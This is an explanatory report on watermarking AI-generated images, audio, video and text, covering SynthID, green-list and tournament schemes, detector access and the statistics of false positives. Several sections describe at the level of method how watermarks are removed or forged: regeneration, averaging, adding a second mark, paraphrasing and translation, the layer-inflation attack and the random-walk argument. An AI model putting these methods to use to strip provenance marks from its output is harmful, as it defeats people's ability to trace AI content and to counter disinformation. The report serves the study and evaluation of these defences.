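To test whether SynthID's watermark was invisible, team members looked at marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to pick out the marked one. The team was satisfied when it guessed right about half the time. Outside raters, like ordinary users, never saw the two versions together. They looked for flaws in 1,000 generated pictures and gave 10,000 ratings for each watermark. SynthID increased the number of flaws they reported by less than any of seven rival watermarks did.

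Gowal and colleagues then compared how well the eight watermarks survived everyday edits. The table shows the results for four of the watermarks, all with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Watermark | Bits carried | Rank for invisibility (of 8) | Detected after everyday edits | Detected after the harshest combinations of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID, version for partners | 136 | 1 | 99.98% | 98% |
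| VideoSeal 1.0 (Meta) | 256 | 2 | 89% | 31% |
| Watermark Anything (Meta) | 32 | 4 | 91% | 56% |
| StegaStamp | 100 | 8 | 72% | 27% |

StegaStamp's mark is the easiest to see. It does very well against noise and poor image quality but badly against cropping and rotation. SynthID is well ahead, though its lead might be smaller in a test that Meta designed, because Google ran this one, chose the edits and trained SynthID to survive edits of this kind.

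Edits are more likely to corrupt a watermark's message than to make the watermark undetectable. After everyday edits, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly without any error correction. If the mistakes fell at random, it would recover all 136 bits from only about 57% of the pictures. The real share is probably higher, because mistakes are likely to cluster in a few badly damaged pictures. But a provider that wants to trace a picture to a customer still has to repeat the important bits, which leaves room for less information.

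#### Sound and moving pictures

Google watermarks every frame of a generated video, so shortened clips and screenshots still contain marked frames (Google DeepMind, 2024). For audio, the software converts the sound into a spectrogram, a chart of its frequencies over time, adds the watermark to it and converts it back into sound. According to Google DeepMind, the detector scans a track at different points, so it can help show that only part of the track came from Google's music generator.

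Researchers have published much less about watermarks in audio and video than in images, so the evidence on removal below is almost all about images. The campaigner with the picture of the flooded station might ask another company's model to turn it into a video, which would contain the original provider's mark only if the mark survived the conversion. *WaTeRFlow* (2025) describes an image watermark designed to survive this step.

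### Four ways to lose a mark

#### Ordinary editing

Everyday edits don't reduce quality for the user, and SynthID's watermark survives nearly all of them. Google limited the strength of its test edits so that a person would still find the results reasonable, so harsher edits might remove more watermarks but would also spoil more pictures. If people edited all 180 billion marked items as Google edited its test photographs, the detector would miss about 36 million of them.

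#### Regeneration by another model

Redrawing a watermarked picture with a different generative model tends to remove the watermark, according to *Diffusion-Based Image Editing for Breaking Robust Watermarks* (2025). The software first adds random noise, which buries fine detail, and the model then reconstructs a clean picture from what remains. The model does this using patterns it learned from natural images, and the watermark isn't one of those patterns.

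As generative models became good at transforming existing pictures, researchers began to question whether image watermarks are still meaningful, according to *When Denoising Becomes Unsigning* (2026). Zhao and colleagues proved in 2024 that regeneration works against any watermark that changes the pixels only slightly. Their theorem needs a few quantities. Δ is the largest distance between a marked picture and its unmarked original, if each picture is treated as a long list of pixel values. Before adding noise, the attacker's software converts the picture into the model's internal representation, and L is the most by which this step can stretch a small difference between pictures. σ is the strength of the noise, which has to follow a normal distribution. If a detector has a false positive rate of α, its detection rate after regeneration can be at most

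Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + LΔ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 1.8% if LΔ/σ equals 1, and 14% if it equals 2. If LΔ/σ equals 5, the limit is 97%, which hardly restricts the detector.

The limit applies to every detector, even one with the secret key and unlimited computing power. Once the noise has made marked and unmarked pictures nearly indistinguishable, no later processing can restore the difference. An attacker can always add more noise, so no mark with a small Δ is safe.

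But the formula doesn't guarantee that the new picture will look like the old one. The attacker also faces a trade-off, because noise destroys the picture along with the mark. In *WaTeRFlow*, regeneration with a lot of noise suppressed the marks but severely degraded the images, and the researchers doubted that the attack was practical. However, in a removal contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, the winning team removed 95.7% of the marks with a negligible loss of quality.

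Some designs escape the theorem because their Δ is large. If the provider hides its pattern in the random noise from which a generator starts, the pattern influences the whole composition. The marked picture is different from the one the model would otherwise have made, but the user never sees the unmarked version. When a model redraws the marked picture, it keeps the composition and therefore much of the mark. Google rejected this kind of watermark because it has to be rebuilt for each model.

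These designs are still vulnerable, even though they escape the theorem. Researchers have since regenerated pictures from fresh noise that contains no trace of the pattern, according to *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field. UnMarker, a removal tool from 2025, instead disturbs the strengths of a picture's spatial frequencies (roughly, how much coarse and fine detail it has). Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner reasoned that any mark able to survive ordinary edits has to be in those strengths, so an attack can disturb them without knowing how the mark works. Against marks that influence the composition, UnMarker cut the best detection rate to 43%. It also damaged pictures less than earlier attacks did. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* calls it the first practical and universal tool of its kind.

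*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) presents a watermark for image generators and a proof that the watermark resists removal, even by attackers who can send the detector batches of images. The value of such a proof depends on which changes to the image it covers.

A provider can also identify a picture without hiding a signal in it. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (2026) describes a check that compares a picture with what the author's generation settings would produce. There is no watermark to remove, and a regenerated copy still matches if it looks like the original. Regeneration never defeated the check in tests on two versions of Stable Diffusion. But the check needs the author's settings, so it is more useful to someone who wants to prove that a picture is theirs than to a platform that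 wants to know whether an unfamiliar picture came from any AI.

#### Averaging many marked pictures

If a provider adds the same pattern to every picture, anyone who collects enough of them can find it. Averaging the pictures blurs their different contents into grey but leaves the pattern. In 2024, researchers tested this on twelve watermarking methods and could remove fixed patterns with little visible damage. Averaging also revealed the pattern of Tree-Ring, a well-known method that hides its mark in the noise from which a picture is generated, and the researchers could then add that pattern to unmarked pictures.

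The remedy is to make the mark depend on the picture, as Google does. Gowal and colleagues also train SynthID so that a mark taken from one picture is unlikely to work on another. They want the same request with the same random seed to produce exactly the same marked picture each time, because an attacker could compare two copies with different marks and isolate what changed.

#### Adding a second watermark

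The simplest attack is to add another watermark on top. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) found that this reliably suppressed the original across 96 combinations of image collections, original marks and added marks. They also trained a classifier that identifies the kind of watermark in an image with 88% to 95% accuracy. Choosing the added mark to suit the original reduced bit accuracy by 25% to 48% and did less visible damage than regeneration.

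The provider can still detect its mark at one end of that range but not at the other. Suppose a mark carries 100 bits that the provider knows in advance, and an attack leaves 75 of them correct. Fewer than one in a million unmarked pictures would match that many by chance, so the provider can still tell that the mark is there, although a message it didn't know in advance would be garbled. If the attack leaves only 52 bits correct, the provider can't tell the picture from an unmarked one, because more than a third of unmarked pictures would match at least as well.

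Google doesn't publish SynthID's encoder, which should make it harder for outsiders to add a second mark of the same kind. But people can also add a second watermark by accident. If the campaigner adds the stranded passengers with an editor that applies its own watermark, the editor may damage the watermark of the company whose model generated the station. The editing company's detector would still identify the picture as AI-generated, but the original company might no longer recognise it as its own output.

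### Has anyone broken SynthID?

In April 2026 a software developer known online as Aloshdenny published work that he said had reverse-engineered SynthID, Google's AI watermarking system. Weatherbed (2026) reports in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that he claimed to show how to strip the mark from generated pictures and insert it into others. Google said this wasn't true. Weatherbed's answer to the question in her headline was "Kind of, but not really."

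The dispute was hard for outsiders to settle, partly because "removing" a watermark can mean several things. An attack that beats Google's detector on one picture in ten exposes a real weakness, but Google could still truthfully say that the attack is unreliable. AIChief's *Google's AI Watermark System Cracked?* reports that Google firmly rejected both of the developer's claims. Removing a watermark lets a fake pass as unmarked, as pictures from generators that don't add watermarks already do, but inserting one could make a genuine photograph look fake.

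Later assessments also differ. Ars Technica concluded on 29 July that SynthID is hard to break, but that it doesn't solve the problem of AI misinformation (*Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break*, 2026). In August, *MarkNull* (2026) reported that SynthID withstood one of the attacks tested but failed catastrophically against more advanced ones, including the paper's own. According to the paper, SynthID failed because Google adds the mark after generation, and the theorem covers marks of this kind. Gowal and colleagues had prepared SynthID for weak regeneration models, and had said that defending against stronger attackers would make the mark more visible or less reliable.

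*MarkNull* tested only 20 pictures, using Google's Gemini app to check whether each still had the mark. Even if an attack had fooled the app all 20 times, its true success rate could be as low as about 86%. But 20 pictures are enough to show that a watermark fails against a determined attacker in a large share of cases, and a watermark that does isn't secure. Both assessments can be right if SynthID is hard to break with obvious methods but much easier for specialists who design an attack.

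Google's public detector lets independent researchers measure removal attacks on thousands of pictures, so they no longer have to argue with the company about them. It also lets attackers check whether their attempts worked and try again. Gowal and colleagues suggest limiting how many checks a person can make per second, which would slow attackers down, though a person with a single picture needs only a few. The detector can also be wrong about genuine photographs. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that it had flagged five apparently real pictures.

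Google can update the detector at any time to recognise marks that an attack has weakened, but it can't improve the marks in pictures that people already have. Anyone who keeps an old picture can wait for a better removal tool.

### Visible marks

Anyone can see a logo in the corner of a picture, whereas checking for SynthID requires uploading the picture. The family in country B who receive the forwarded picture of the flooded station would know at once that AI had made it if the screenshot hadn't cropped the logo off. But visible marks are easier to remove, and Gowal and colleagues consider them ineffective now that neural networks can erase them automatically.

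On 14 August 2026, Google began letting users remove the visible watermarks from its AI content, while the invisible SynthID watermark stays (Bonk, 2026, *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*). The option is in Gemini, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images*. OpenAI had already told users of its early image generator, DALL-E 2, that they could remove the row of coloured squares it put on pictures.

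Google's change probably makes little difference to people who want to deceive, since they could already crop out the logo in a few seconds. It matters more for people who would have left the logo in place. A teacher will be glad to have a poster without it, but when that poster turns up elsewhere, readers will see no sign that AI made it. To find out, they now depend on the user adding a label, which EU law requires only of some professional users, or on someone checking the file for SynthID.

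### Whom the mark stops

For careless people, SynthID is by far the best measure so far. A picture they send through several messaging apps and re-post in another country will almost certainly still carry the mark. Location blocks and metadata offer nothing comparable. But the mark only has an effect if someone checks for it, as someone in country B would have to do with the picture of the flooded station.

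A motivated individual has better odds of removing the mark, since published attacks exist and the better ones seem to reduce quality too little for a casual viewer to notice. One successful removal is enough, because if the first person to post the flooded station has removed the mark, the thousands who innocently forward it will all be spreading an unmarked copy.

In 2023, researchers at the University of Maryland broke every watermark they tested, but they drew different conclusions from such results. Tom Goldstein thinks that "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things" and sees watermarks as a form of harm reduction, according to TRAILS's *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks—and Broke All of Them*. Soheil Feizi doubted that watermarks were a good use of a company's resources. Goldstein's view has held up better, at least for images. Attackers have improved, but watermarks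 also survive everyday use better than they did, and the McConnell picture shows that people who spread a political hoax don't always remove the mark.

An organised group has the resources to develop its own attack on a watermark. It can also use an open-weight model that adds no watermark, in which case Google's detector will correctly find none.

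## Watermarking text

Image watermarks work because a picture contains more detail than people can see. Text has no spare detail, and Goedecke (2026), who blogs about AI and software, points out in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* that readers would notice almost any change to a sentence. Providers therefore hide the watermark in the model's choice between words that would work equally well. A secret key and the preceding words determine the choice, so anyone with the key can later check whether a text's words fit the key.

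### Counting green words

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed the green list, the easiest scheme to follow. A language model writes one token at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability at each step. (The examples below treat a token as a whole word.) Before the model picks a word, the watermarking software combines the previous word with the key to get a number, which it uses to split the vocabulary randomly into a green half and a red half. The split changes from word to word, so "grey" might be green after "and" but red after "the". In the strictest version, the model can use only green words.

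The strict version spoils the text wherever only one word fits. After "Barack" the model nearly always needs "Obama", and half the time "Obama" would be red. A softer rule only raises the odds of the green words, by a factor of about seven in the main example. In an example from slides by Raschka (2026), the model can continue "The weather today is cold and" with grey (50%), overcast (30%), gloomy (15%) or cloudy (5%). If overcast and cloudy are green, the softer rule raises their combined chance from 35% to 80%. But a word the model considers 99.9% likely stays above 99% even if it is red.

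The detector doesn't need the model. It uses the key to work out which words were green at each position, and counts them. People who don't know the key use about half green words by chance, so the question is whether the count is too high to be luck. If G of the T words in a text are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − T/2) / (√T/2)

which is the surplus of green words measured in standard deviations.

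Suppose a chatbot with this kind of mark writes a 200-word article in which 130 words are green. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the z-score is 4.24. About one unmarked text in 90,000 scores that high. If an editor then rewrites the second half, the 100 untouched words still include about 65 green ones, and the 100 new words include about 50. The expected count falls to 115 and the z-score to 2.12. About one unmarked text in 60 scores that high.

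The strength of evidence needed depends on how many texts someone checks. If a university tested 60,000 essays that students had written themselves and treated a z-score of 2.12 as proof of AI use, it would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. With a threshold of 4.24, it would probably flag one or none.

A longer text partly offsets the dilution. With the same 57.5% of its words green, a 400-word article has 230 green words and z = 3.0, and a score that high occurs by chance in about one in 740 texts. The diluted article would need 800 words, four times the original length, to get back to z = 4.24.

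The editor could lower the count further with the same number of changes. A word's colour depends on the word before it, so replacing every second word would put a new word before each surviving one and reduce the expected count to 100.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested texts of 200 tokens from a small model. With a threshold of z = 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would reach, the detector found 98.4% of the marked ones. Most of the texts it missed were ones where the model had little choice of words, typically because it was repeating passages it had memorised. Human writers can set off the detector by repeating themselves. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack" and a speech contains the name thirty times, one coincidence produces thirty green words. A detector can avoid this by counting each repeated pair only once.

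### Google's tournament

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text to watermark Claude's text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind described SynthID-Text in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text* traces it to a scheme that Scott Aaronson sketched at OpenAI in 2022. Anthropic hasn't published the exact settings it uses for Claude, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*, so what follows is Google's published method.

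The software combines the key with the last four tokens to get a seed, a number that fixes the scores for the next step. From the seed it gives every word in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament. Raschka's slides use three rounds for the weather sentence:

| Word | Model's probability | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
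| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The software then draws eight entrants according to the model's probabilities, so the same word can enter several times. Suppose it draws grey four times, overcast twice, and gloomy and cloudy once each. In round 1, one grey beats an overcast, and two other greys meet, so one of them goes through. The other overcast ties with gloomy and wins on a coin toss, and cloudy ties with the last grey and also wins the toss. In round 2, overcast beats one grey by 1 to 0, while the other grey ties with cloudy and wins the toss. Grey beats overcast in the final, so the model writes "grey". If the preceding four words or the key were different, the scores would be different and overcast might win.

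Google generally used 30 rounds in its experiments. Actually running a tournament that long would require more than a billion entrants per word, so the software can instead calculate how each round shifts the probabilities.

The tournament doesn't favour any word on average, because a word is as likely to get a 0 as a 1. This holds only if two entrants meet in each match. With three or more, the mark gets stronger, but the model's wording differs more from what it would otherwise have written. Google tested the two-entrant version on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked responses.

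To check a text, the detector recomputes the scores of all its tokens and averages them. Unmarked text should average 0.5, and marked text only slightly more. In an experiment in *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026), marked texts averaged 0.548. But a text of 100 tokens has 3,000 scores after 30 rounds, and an average of 0.548 over that many scores is more than five standard deviations above 0.5.

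### Text that leaves the model no choice

A word can carry the watermark only where the model could have produced a different one. In the first round, the winner's score is 1 with probability (3 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two draws from the model's probabilities give the same word. For the weather sentence, C is about 0.37, so the winner scores 1 about 66% of the time. If only one next word is possible, C is 1 and the figure drops to 50%, the same as for unmarked text.

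Factual writing leaves less room for a watermark because the model is often certain of the next word. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. Code often has to be exact too, although its explanatory comments can carry the mark. If a user asks Claude to correct only the grammar and punctuation of an essay, the mark can appear only in the corrections, which may be too few for it to be detected.

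Short texts have the same problem, because there are few choices to add up. Omidi and colleagues cite Google's own results for SynthID-Text on a small model, Gemma-7B. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector found about 85% of marked texts of 400 tokens, but at most about 30% of those of 50 tokens. These rates vary a lot with the set-up, since Omidi and colleagues reached 88% with only 100 tokens from the same model.

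The problem may get worse as models improve. Larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, as Dathathri and colleagues note, and training on human feedback can narrow their choices further. Tests on small models may therefore overstate the watermark's strength in the best commercial models.

Developers can also limit or remove a model's choice of words. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks something other than the most probable word, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. Two other settings, top-k and top-p, exclude unlikely words. According to Anthropic, six older Claude models may lose the mark when a developer changes any of the three settings from its default: Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. Less choice would explain this for low settings, but a higher temperature gives the model more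 choice, so part of the cause may be in how Anthropic added the mark to these models.

Anthropic's stated gaps include short, heavily edited or translated passages and text from models that didn't yet support the mark. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text. It also isn't evidence that another company's AI didn't write it, because other companies have different keys.

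A watermark detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If a student writes an essay in Chinese and has Claude translate it into English, the translation carries a full watermark because Claude chose every English word, although all the ideas are hers. If she writes the essay in English and Claude only fixes thirty commas, there is practically no watermark.

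### Which companies mark text

Google has watermarked text in the Gemini app and website since May 2024, according to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). At first, the watermark didn't cover everything Gemini wrote. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes tests that can reveal a watermark just by sending a model many prompts. The tests easily detected SynthID-Text on an open model to which the researchers had added it, but found no trace of it in Gemini 1.5 Flash through Google's service for software developers, which agreed with what Google had said. A company that built a chatbot on that service in 2024 would have been sending out unmarked text.

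In early July 2026, Goedecke knew of no provider except Google that said it watermarked text. Anthropic said in August that it did too. OpenAI uses SynthID for images, but Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) calls text "a different story". Goedecke had noticed unusual space characters in text copied from ChatGPT and wondered whether OpenAI and Anthropic were using look-alike characters as a mark. Anthropic has since said that its watermark uses no hidden characters. A mark made of look-alike characters would be easy to remove by replacing them with ordinary ones. The transition period for systems already on the EU market ended on 2 December 2026, so OpenAI must now mark ChatGPT's text there too.

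### Rewriting and translating

Outsiders can't easily measure how well Google's watermark survives in practice. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) explains that people who check a text in Gemini get only a yes-or-no answer, with no score. The paper's evaluators therefore tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. Most of the figures below also come from research set-ups, and results for Claude or Gemini could be better or worse.

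Google DeepMind says that the watermark survives cropping, changes to a few words and mild paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. This is consistent with the design, in which a word keeps its original scores only if the four tokens before it are also unchanged. Replacing every fifth word would in theory erase the watermark, but real editors leave whole sentences alone, and those sentences remain watermarked.

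*Vaporizer* (2026) reports tests of several kinds of rewriting, including word changes, paraphrasing models, and translation into French, German or Spanish and back into English. The best paraphrasing model enabled text watermarked with SynthID-Text to evade detection in 14% of cases, and translation did so less often. By contrast, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an attack that removed green-list watermarks almost 100% of the time by replacing words with synonyms. Part of the difference is that this attack was designed to remove the watermark, whereas an ordinary paraphrasing model is not and leaves many phrases intact. The two results also involve different watermarks.

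Translating a text into another language and back probably removes less of a watermark than translating it once, because an English sentence that goes through German often comes back with many of the same words. The Berlin magazine's readers get the German, in which almost none of the original tokens survive, so a mark like SynthID's should be almost entirely lost. If the magazine has Claude translate the article, the German version gets a new mark. If it uses another company's translation tool, there may be no mark at all, because the European Commission's guidelines treat AI translation as a minor alteration that doesn't need marking. The article could therefore end up unmarked even if the magazine, the translation company and Anthropic all followed the rules.

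A watermark that carries a message is even more fragile. *WeaveMark* (2026) describes a way to hide 16 bits in a text, enough to distinguish 65,536 customers or record the country where a user requested it. For 200-token passages, translation into another language and back was the hardest test for every method. *WeaveMark* recovered the message 36.6% of the time and the best competing method 4.0%, so even with *WeaveMark* a provider would lose the country code in nearly two out of three such cases.

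One way to help a watermark survive paraphrasing is to mark the meaning of whole sentences instead of single words. The software has the model draft several versions of a sentence, which takes more computing, and keeps one whose meaning falls in a region set by the watermark's key. A paraphrase usually keeps the meaning and therefore the mark. In *SAMark* (2026), the detection rate of such a watermark was 5.4 percentage points lower under a stronger paraphrasing attack than under a weaker one. The drop for UPV, a word-level watermark, was 21.8 points. These figures come from the designers of the methods. *SemField* (2026) takes a similar approach and tests it against rewriting of the whole document.

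Watermarks that survive heavy editing are also easier to forge. Someone can insert a libel about a politician into a harmless watermarked article, and the detector will still attribute the text to the provider's model. The survey describes this trade-off between robustness and resistance to forgery as fundamental, which means that a high survival rate isn't always good for regulators.

### An attack on SynthID-Text

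Omidi and colleagues found that if the detector for Google's watermark simply averages the scores, adding tournament rounds helps only up to a point. Later rounds have little left to choose between, so they add mostly noise. On Gemma-7B, the detection rate rose from 4% with one round to 88% with 28, then fell to 1% with 100, no better than the false positive rate.

*Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, a paper listed by the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, describes an attack that can "completely break" SynthID-Text, according to its abstract. Broadly, the attacker asks the watermarked model for the same next word many times and chooses among the answers with a random tournament, which adds rounds to the watermark's own. In tests on 1,000 texts that the detector had recognised before the attack, it recognised 5%, 0% and 1% afterwards, depending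 on the model.

The longer paper is more cautious because the attack rests on several assumptions. One is that the detector uses the simple average. A Bayesian detector, which learns from examples how much each round's scores reveal, kept its detection rate as rounds were added, though it takes more computing. Five extra rounds also require the attacker to send 32 requests per token, or 3,200 for a 100-token paragraph, which a provider could notice. The tests used small models and short texts. Because Anthropic hasn't published Claude's settings, outsiders can't tell whether the attack would work on it.

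The effect is also surprisingly large. Five extra rounds reduced detection to almost nothing, although by the paper's theory detection should be only slightly worse with 35 rounds than with 30. The attacked texts' average score was 0.486, below the 0.5 expected for unmarked text. Something besides the extra rounds may have lowered the scores, and another research group should repeat the experiment before a regulator relies on it.

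### The removal tools of August 2026

Most people who wanted to remove Claude's watermark looked for a free tool. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic's Claude update* (2026) reports that developers released several within days of Anthropic's announcement, including one with more than 4,500 stars on GitHub (a rough measure of interest). Many of these tools only delete metadata or hidden characters, which does not affect a watermark made of word choices.

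Guillaume Meyer's Watermarks Remover became the most popular removal tool. SC Media reported on 13 August that Meyer had admitted that its rewriting part, the only part that could affect the mark, didn't work yet. Six days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* that the tool, which had more than 14,000 stars, did rewrite text but didn't guarantee that the mark was gone. Meyer told Business Insider that he supports attributing content but objects to a method that treats authorship as "a binary thing", since it marks text that Claude only helped to edit. His objection is reasonable, as the example of the translated essay shows.

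Nobody outside Anthropic could check whether these removal tools worked, because the company hadn't released a detector. A developer could show that a tool had changed the words, but not that it had changed enough of them. Some users may have been cleaning text that had no mark. Stanciuc wrote that marking had begun on 2 August, but on 14 August Anthropic was still saying that future models would have the watermark and that older models would get it over the coming months. In early December only approved organisations could use the detector, so the makers of removal tools still couldn't test their claims. SC Media also considers it a security risk for customers to run unfamiliar software on their own documents.

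Goedecke argues that people don't need special tools to remove a watermark. Any reasonably good model that doesn't watermark its output can paraphrase the text, and if there is a public detector, people can keep adjusting the wording until the test comes back negative. The results from *Vaporizer* suggest that one pass with an ordinary paraphrasing model often isn't enough, but people can make several passes.

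### Whether any mark can last

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) go further in *Watermarks in the Sand*. They argue that an attacker with limited computing power can remove any watermark without clearly reducing the quality of the content. The attacker doesn't need to know the key or even which watermark the provider uses. Their argument covers images as well as text and, unlike the theorem about redrawn images, doesn't assume that the mark makes only small changes.

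The attack rests on two assumptions. The first is that the attacker can tell whether a changed text is still as good an answer to the original request. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality at least some of the time, and that a long enough chain of such changes can lead from any good answer to any other. The attacker replaces a few words, keeps the change if the text is still as good, undoes it if not, and repeats this many times.

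This erases any mark because only a small share of the good essays that could answer a particular question can count as marked. If the share were larger, many essays by people would test as marked too. The attacker's changes don't depend on the key that determines which essays are marked, so after enough changes the text is in effect a random good essay. If the false positive rate is 1%, that essay has a 99% chance of being unmarked. The basic theorem guarantees only about half that success rate, because it assumes that the chain of changes connects only answers of at least median quality. An extended version gets close to the full rate.

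The attacker doesn't have to preserve the text's meaning, whereas the paraphrasing tests require the new text to say the same thing. A cheating student, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade as the watermarked one.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on news articles of about 200 tokens. A small, older model proposed the changes, and other models judged the quality. The last column shows how GPT-4, which took no part in the attack, rated the attacked text against the original, from −1 (much worse) to 1 (much better).

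| Watermark | z before | z after | GPT-4's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list (Kirchenbauer and colleagues) | 6.24 | 1.63 | −0.09 |
| Unigram, a variant meant to withstand editing | 8.21 | 1.46 | −0.08 |
| A scheme that preserves the model's word probabilities | 3.54 | 0.75 | −0.07 |

A detector that accepts 5% false positives flags text with a z-score above about 1.64. After the attack, the average scores for all three marks were below even that lax threshold. The green list's was only just below it, and the third scheme's was less than half of it. The small model couldn't have written the articles alone. When Zhang and colleagues had it write 40 of them from scratch, GPT-4 strongly preferred the marked original every time, so it was the judging that made the attack work.

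One objection to the argument is that the attack takes too much computation, and Zhang and colleagues concede that it isn't very efficient. Each step needs one model to propose a change and another to judge it. The attack must continue until the text no longer depends on the original, and it's hard to know how many steps that takes for real essays. If it took millions, the theorem would still be true, but students would be unlikely to use the attack.

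Another reply is that the attack can damage the text. One published example is an essay on whether beginners are more likely than experts to make important contributions to a field. The watermarked version states the claim correctly, but the attacked version attributes to scholars the saying that "the beginner is king", which a teacher would probably notice. Such errors matter even more in a legal letter or a news report, where the facts have to stay the same. An attacker who accepts only edits that preserve the facts has fewer to choose from, and the chain of edits may get stuck.

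Longer texts help the defender less than the green-list arithmetic suggests. In that example, the editor rewrote half the text, and more words restored part of the signal. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the z-score for marked texts kept rising with length, even beyond 400 tokens, but the z-score for attacked texts levelled off. If the attacker works through the whole text, extra length mostly adds to the attacker's work.

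Zhang and colleagues expected better models to help attackers more than defenders, because checking a text is easier than writing one. Better models have also made the attack less necessary. Someone with a good open-weight model that adds no watermark needs to remove one only if the watermarked model is clearly better at the job. Zhang and colleagues still consider weaker watermarks useful against people who make little effort, and for keeping AI text from accidentally entering training data. For disinformation, they think verifying where a text came from often matters more than knowing whether an AI wrote it.

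## Finding marked outputs and tracing their source

As of December 2026, almost anyone can check whether a picture still carries the most common watermark, but very few people can check a text for one.

### Who can run which detector

Google opened its SynthID Detector website to everyone in October, after testing it with journalists and researchers for more than a year. The site checks image, video and audio files for the watermark that Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao add, according to Rijo's *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (2026). Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. Google told Simons that there is no other way to get access, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (2026). OpenAI has its own public page that checks images and audio, but it finds only OpenAI's marks.

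Google caps the number of checks per day and bans bulk checking by software. These limits are workable for a person with one suspicious picture, but not for a fact-checking organisation with thousands. The Transparency Code obliges signatories, including Google, to give regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers free access with no limit on volume. InfoQ (2026) reported that in May Google offered organisations early access to a separate service that other software can call, which may be how it intends to comply.

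The public cannot use the text detectors. Anthropic offers a private preview to regulators, law enforcement, news organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational institutions and EU civil society groups, along with some companies that have to check their own Claude outputs. OpenAI announced a text watermark on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, and opened its detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. The code allows such restrictions only until better methods exist. For now, a university can apply to test a student's essay, but a student it accuses cannot repeat the test.

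People also have to trust a detector with whatever they upload, which may be an unpublished photograph or a confidential letter. Signatories must delete the content as soon as the check is over, but they may keep minimal data for a limited time to prevent abuse. Google deletes uploads after returning a result but keeps a signature of each file for 24 hours. It's debatable whether that signature counts as minimal data, since it's derived from the file.

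### One check instead of a hundred

If a hundred companies run the same open-weight model for customers and each marks its outputs with its own secret key, a person who finds a suspicious text would have to try a hundred detectors, as Hof (2026) points out in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*. He thinks there are probably hundreds of such companies. They can't solve this by sharing their keys, because anyone with a key can work out how to remove the mark with few changes or add it to text a person wrote.

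Signed metadata doesn't have this problem, because the key for checking it is public. For watermarks, the Transparency Code gives signatories until February 2027 to adopt at least one workaround. They can let a common service pass each file to the relevant detectors, put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that identifies the right detector, or run a shared detector that any signatory can join. They may also propose an alternative that works comparably well.

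Checking a file with more detectors raises the chance of a false positive. If a service sends a picture to 100 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and their mistakes are independent, about 9.5% of unmarked pictures will set off at least one of them. To bring the combined rate back to 0.1%, each detector would need a rate of about one in 100,000, and would then miss more marked pictures. A signpost avoids this because the service runs only one detector. But anyone who can read a signpost can probably delete it or copy it onto another picture.

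Google's portal already comes close to a shared detector, but only because its partners all use Google's technology, so it isn't much help to a start-up that uses something else. The small companies that run open-weight models may also struggle to pay for a detector. The code lets signatories with fewer than a million monthly users charge heavy users a reasonable fee if the service is expensive to run. It also requires a signatory that shuts down to hand its detector to the authorities so that they can still recognise its old outputs.

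### What a hit is worth

Suppose people upload 10 million pictures to a social network that scans all of them. Its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. How far the network can trust a hit again depends on how many of the pictures carry the mark:

| | 5% of uploads marked | 0.05% of uploads marked |
|---|---|---|
| Marked pictures | 500,000 | 5,000 |
| Marked pictures found | 450,000 | 4,500 |
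| Marked pictures missed | 50,000 | 500 |
| Unmarked pictures wrongly flagged | 9,500 | 9,995 |
| Share of hits that are right | about 98% | about 31% |

Calculating with odds gives the same result. The detection rate is 900 times the false positive rate, so a hit multiplies the odds that a picture carries the mark by 900. If 5% of pictures are marked, a hit raises the odds from 1:19 to 900:19, or about 47:1. If 0.05% are marked, it raises them from 1:1,999 to 900:1,999, which is still worse than even.

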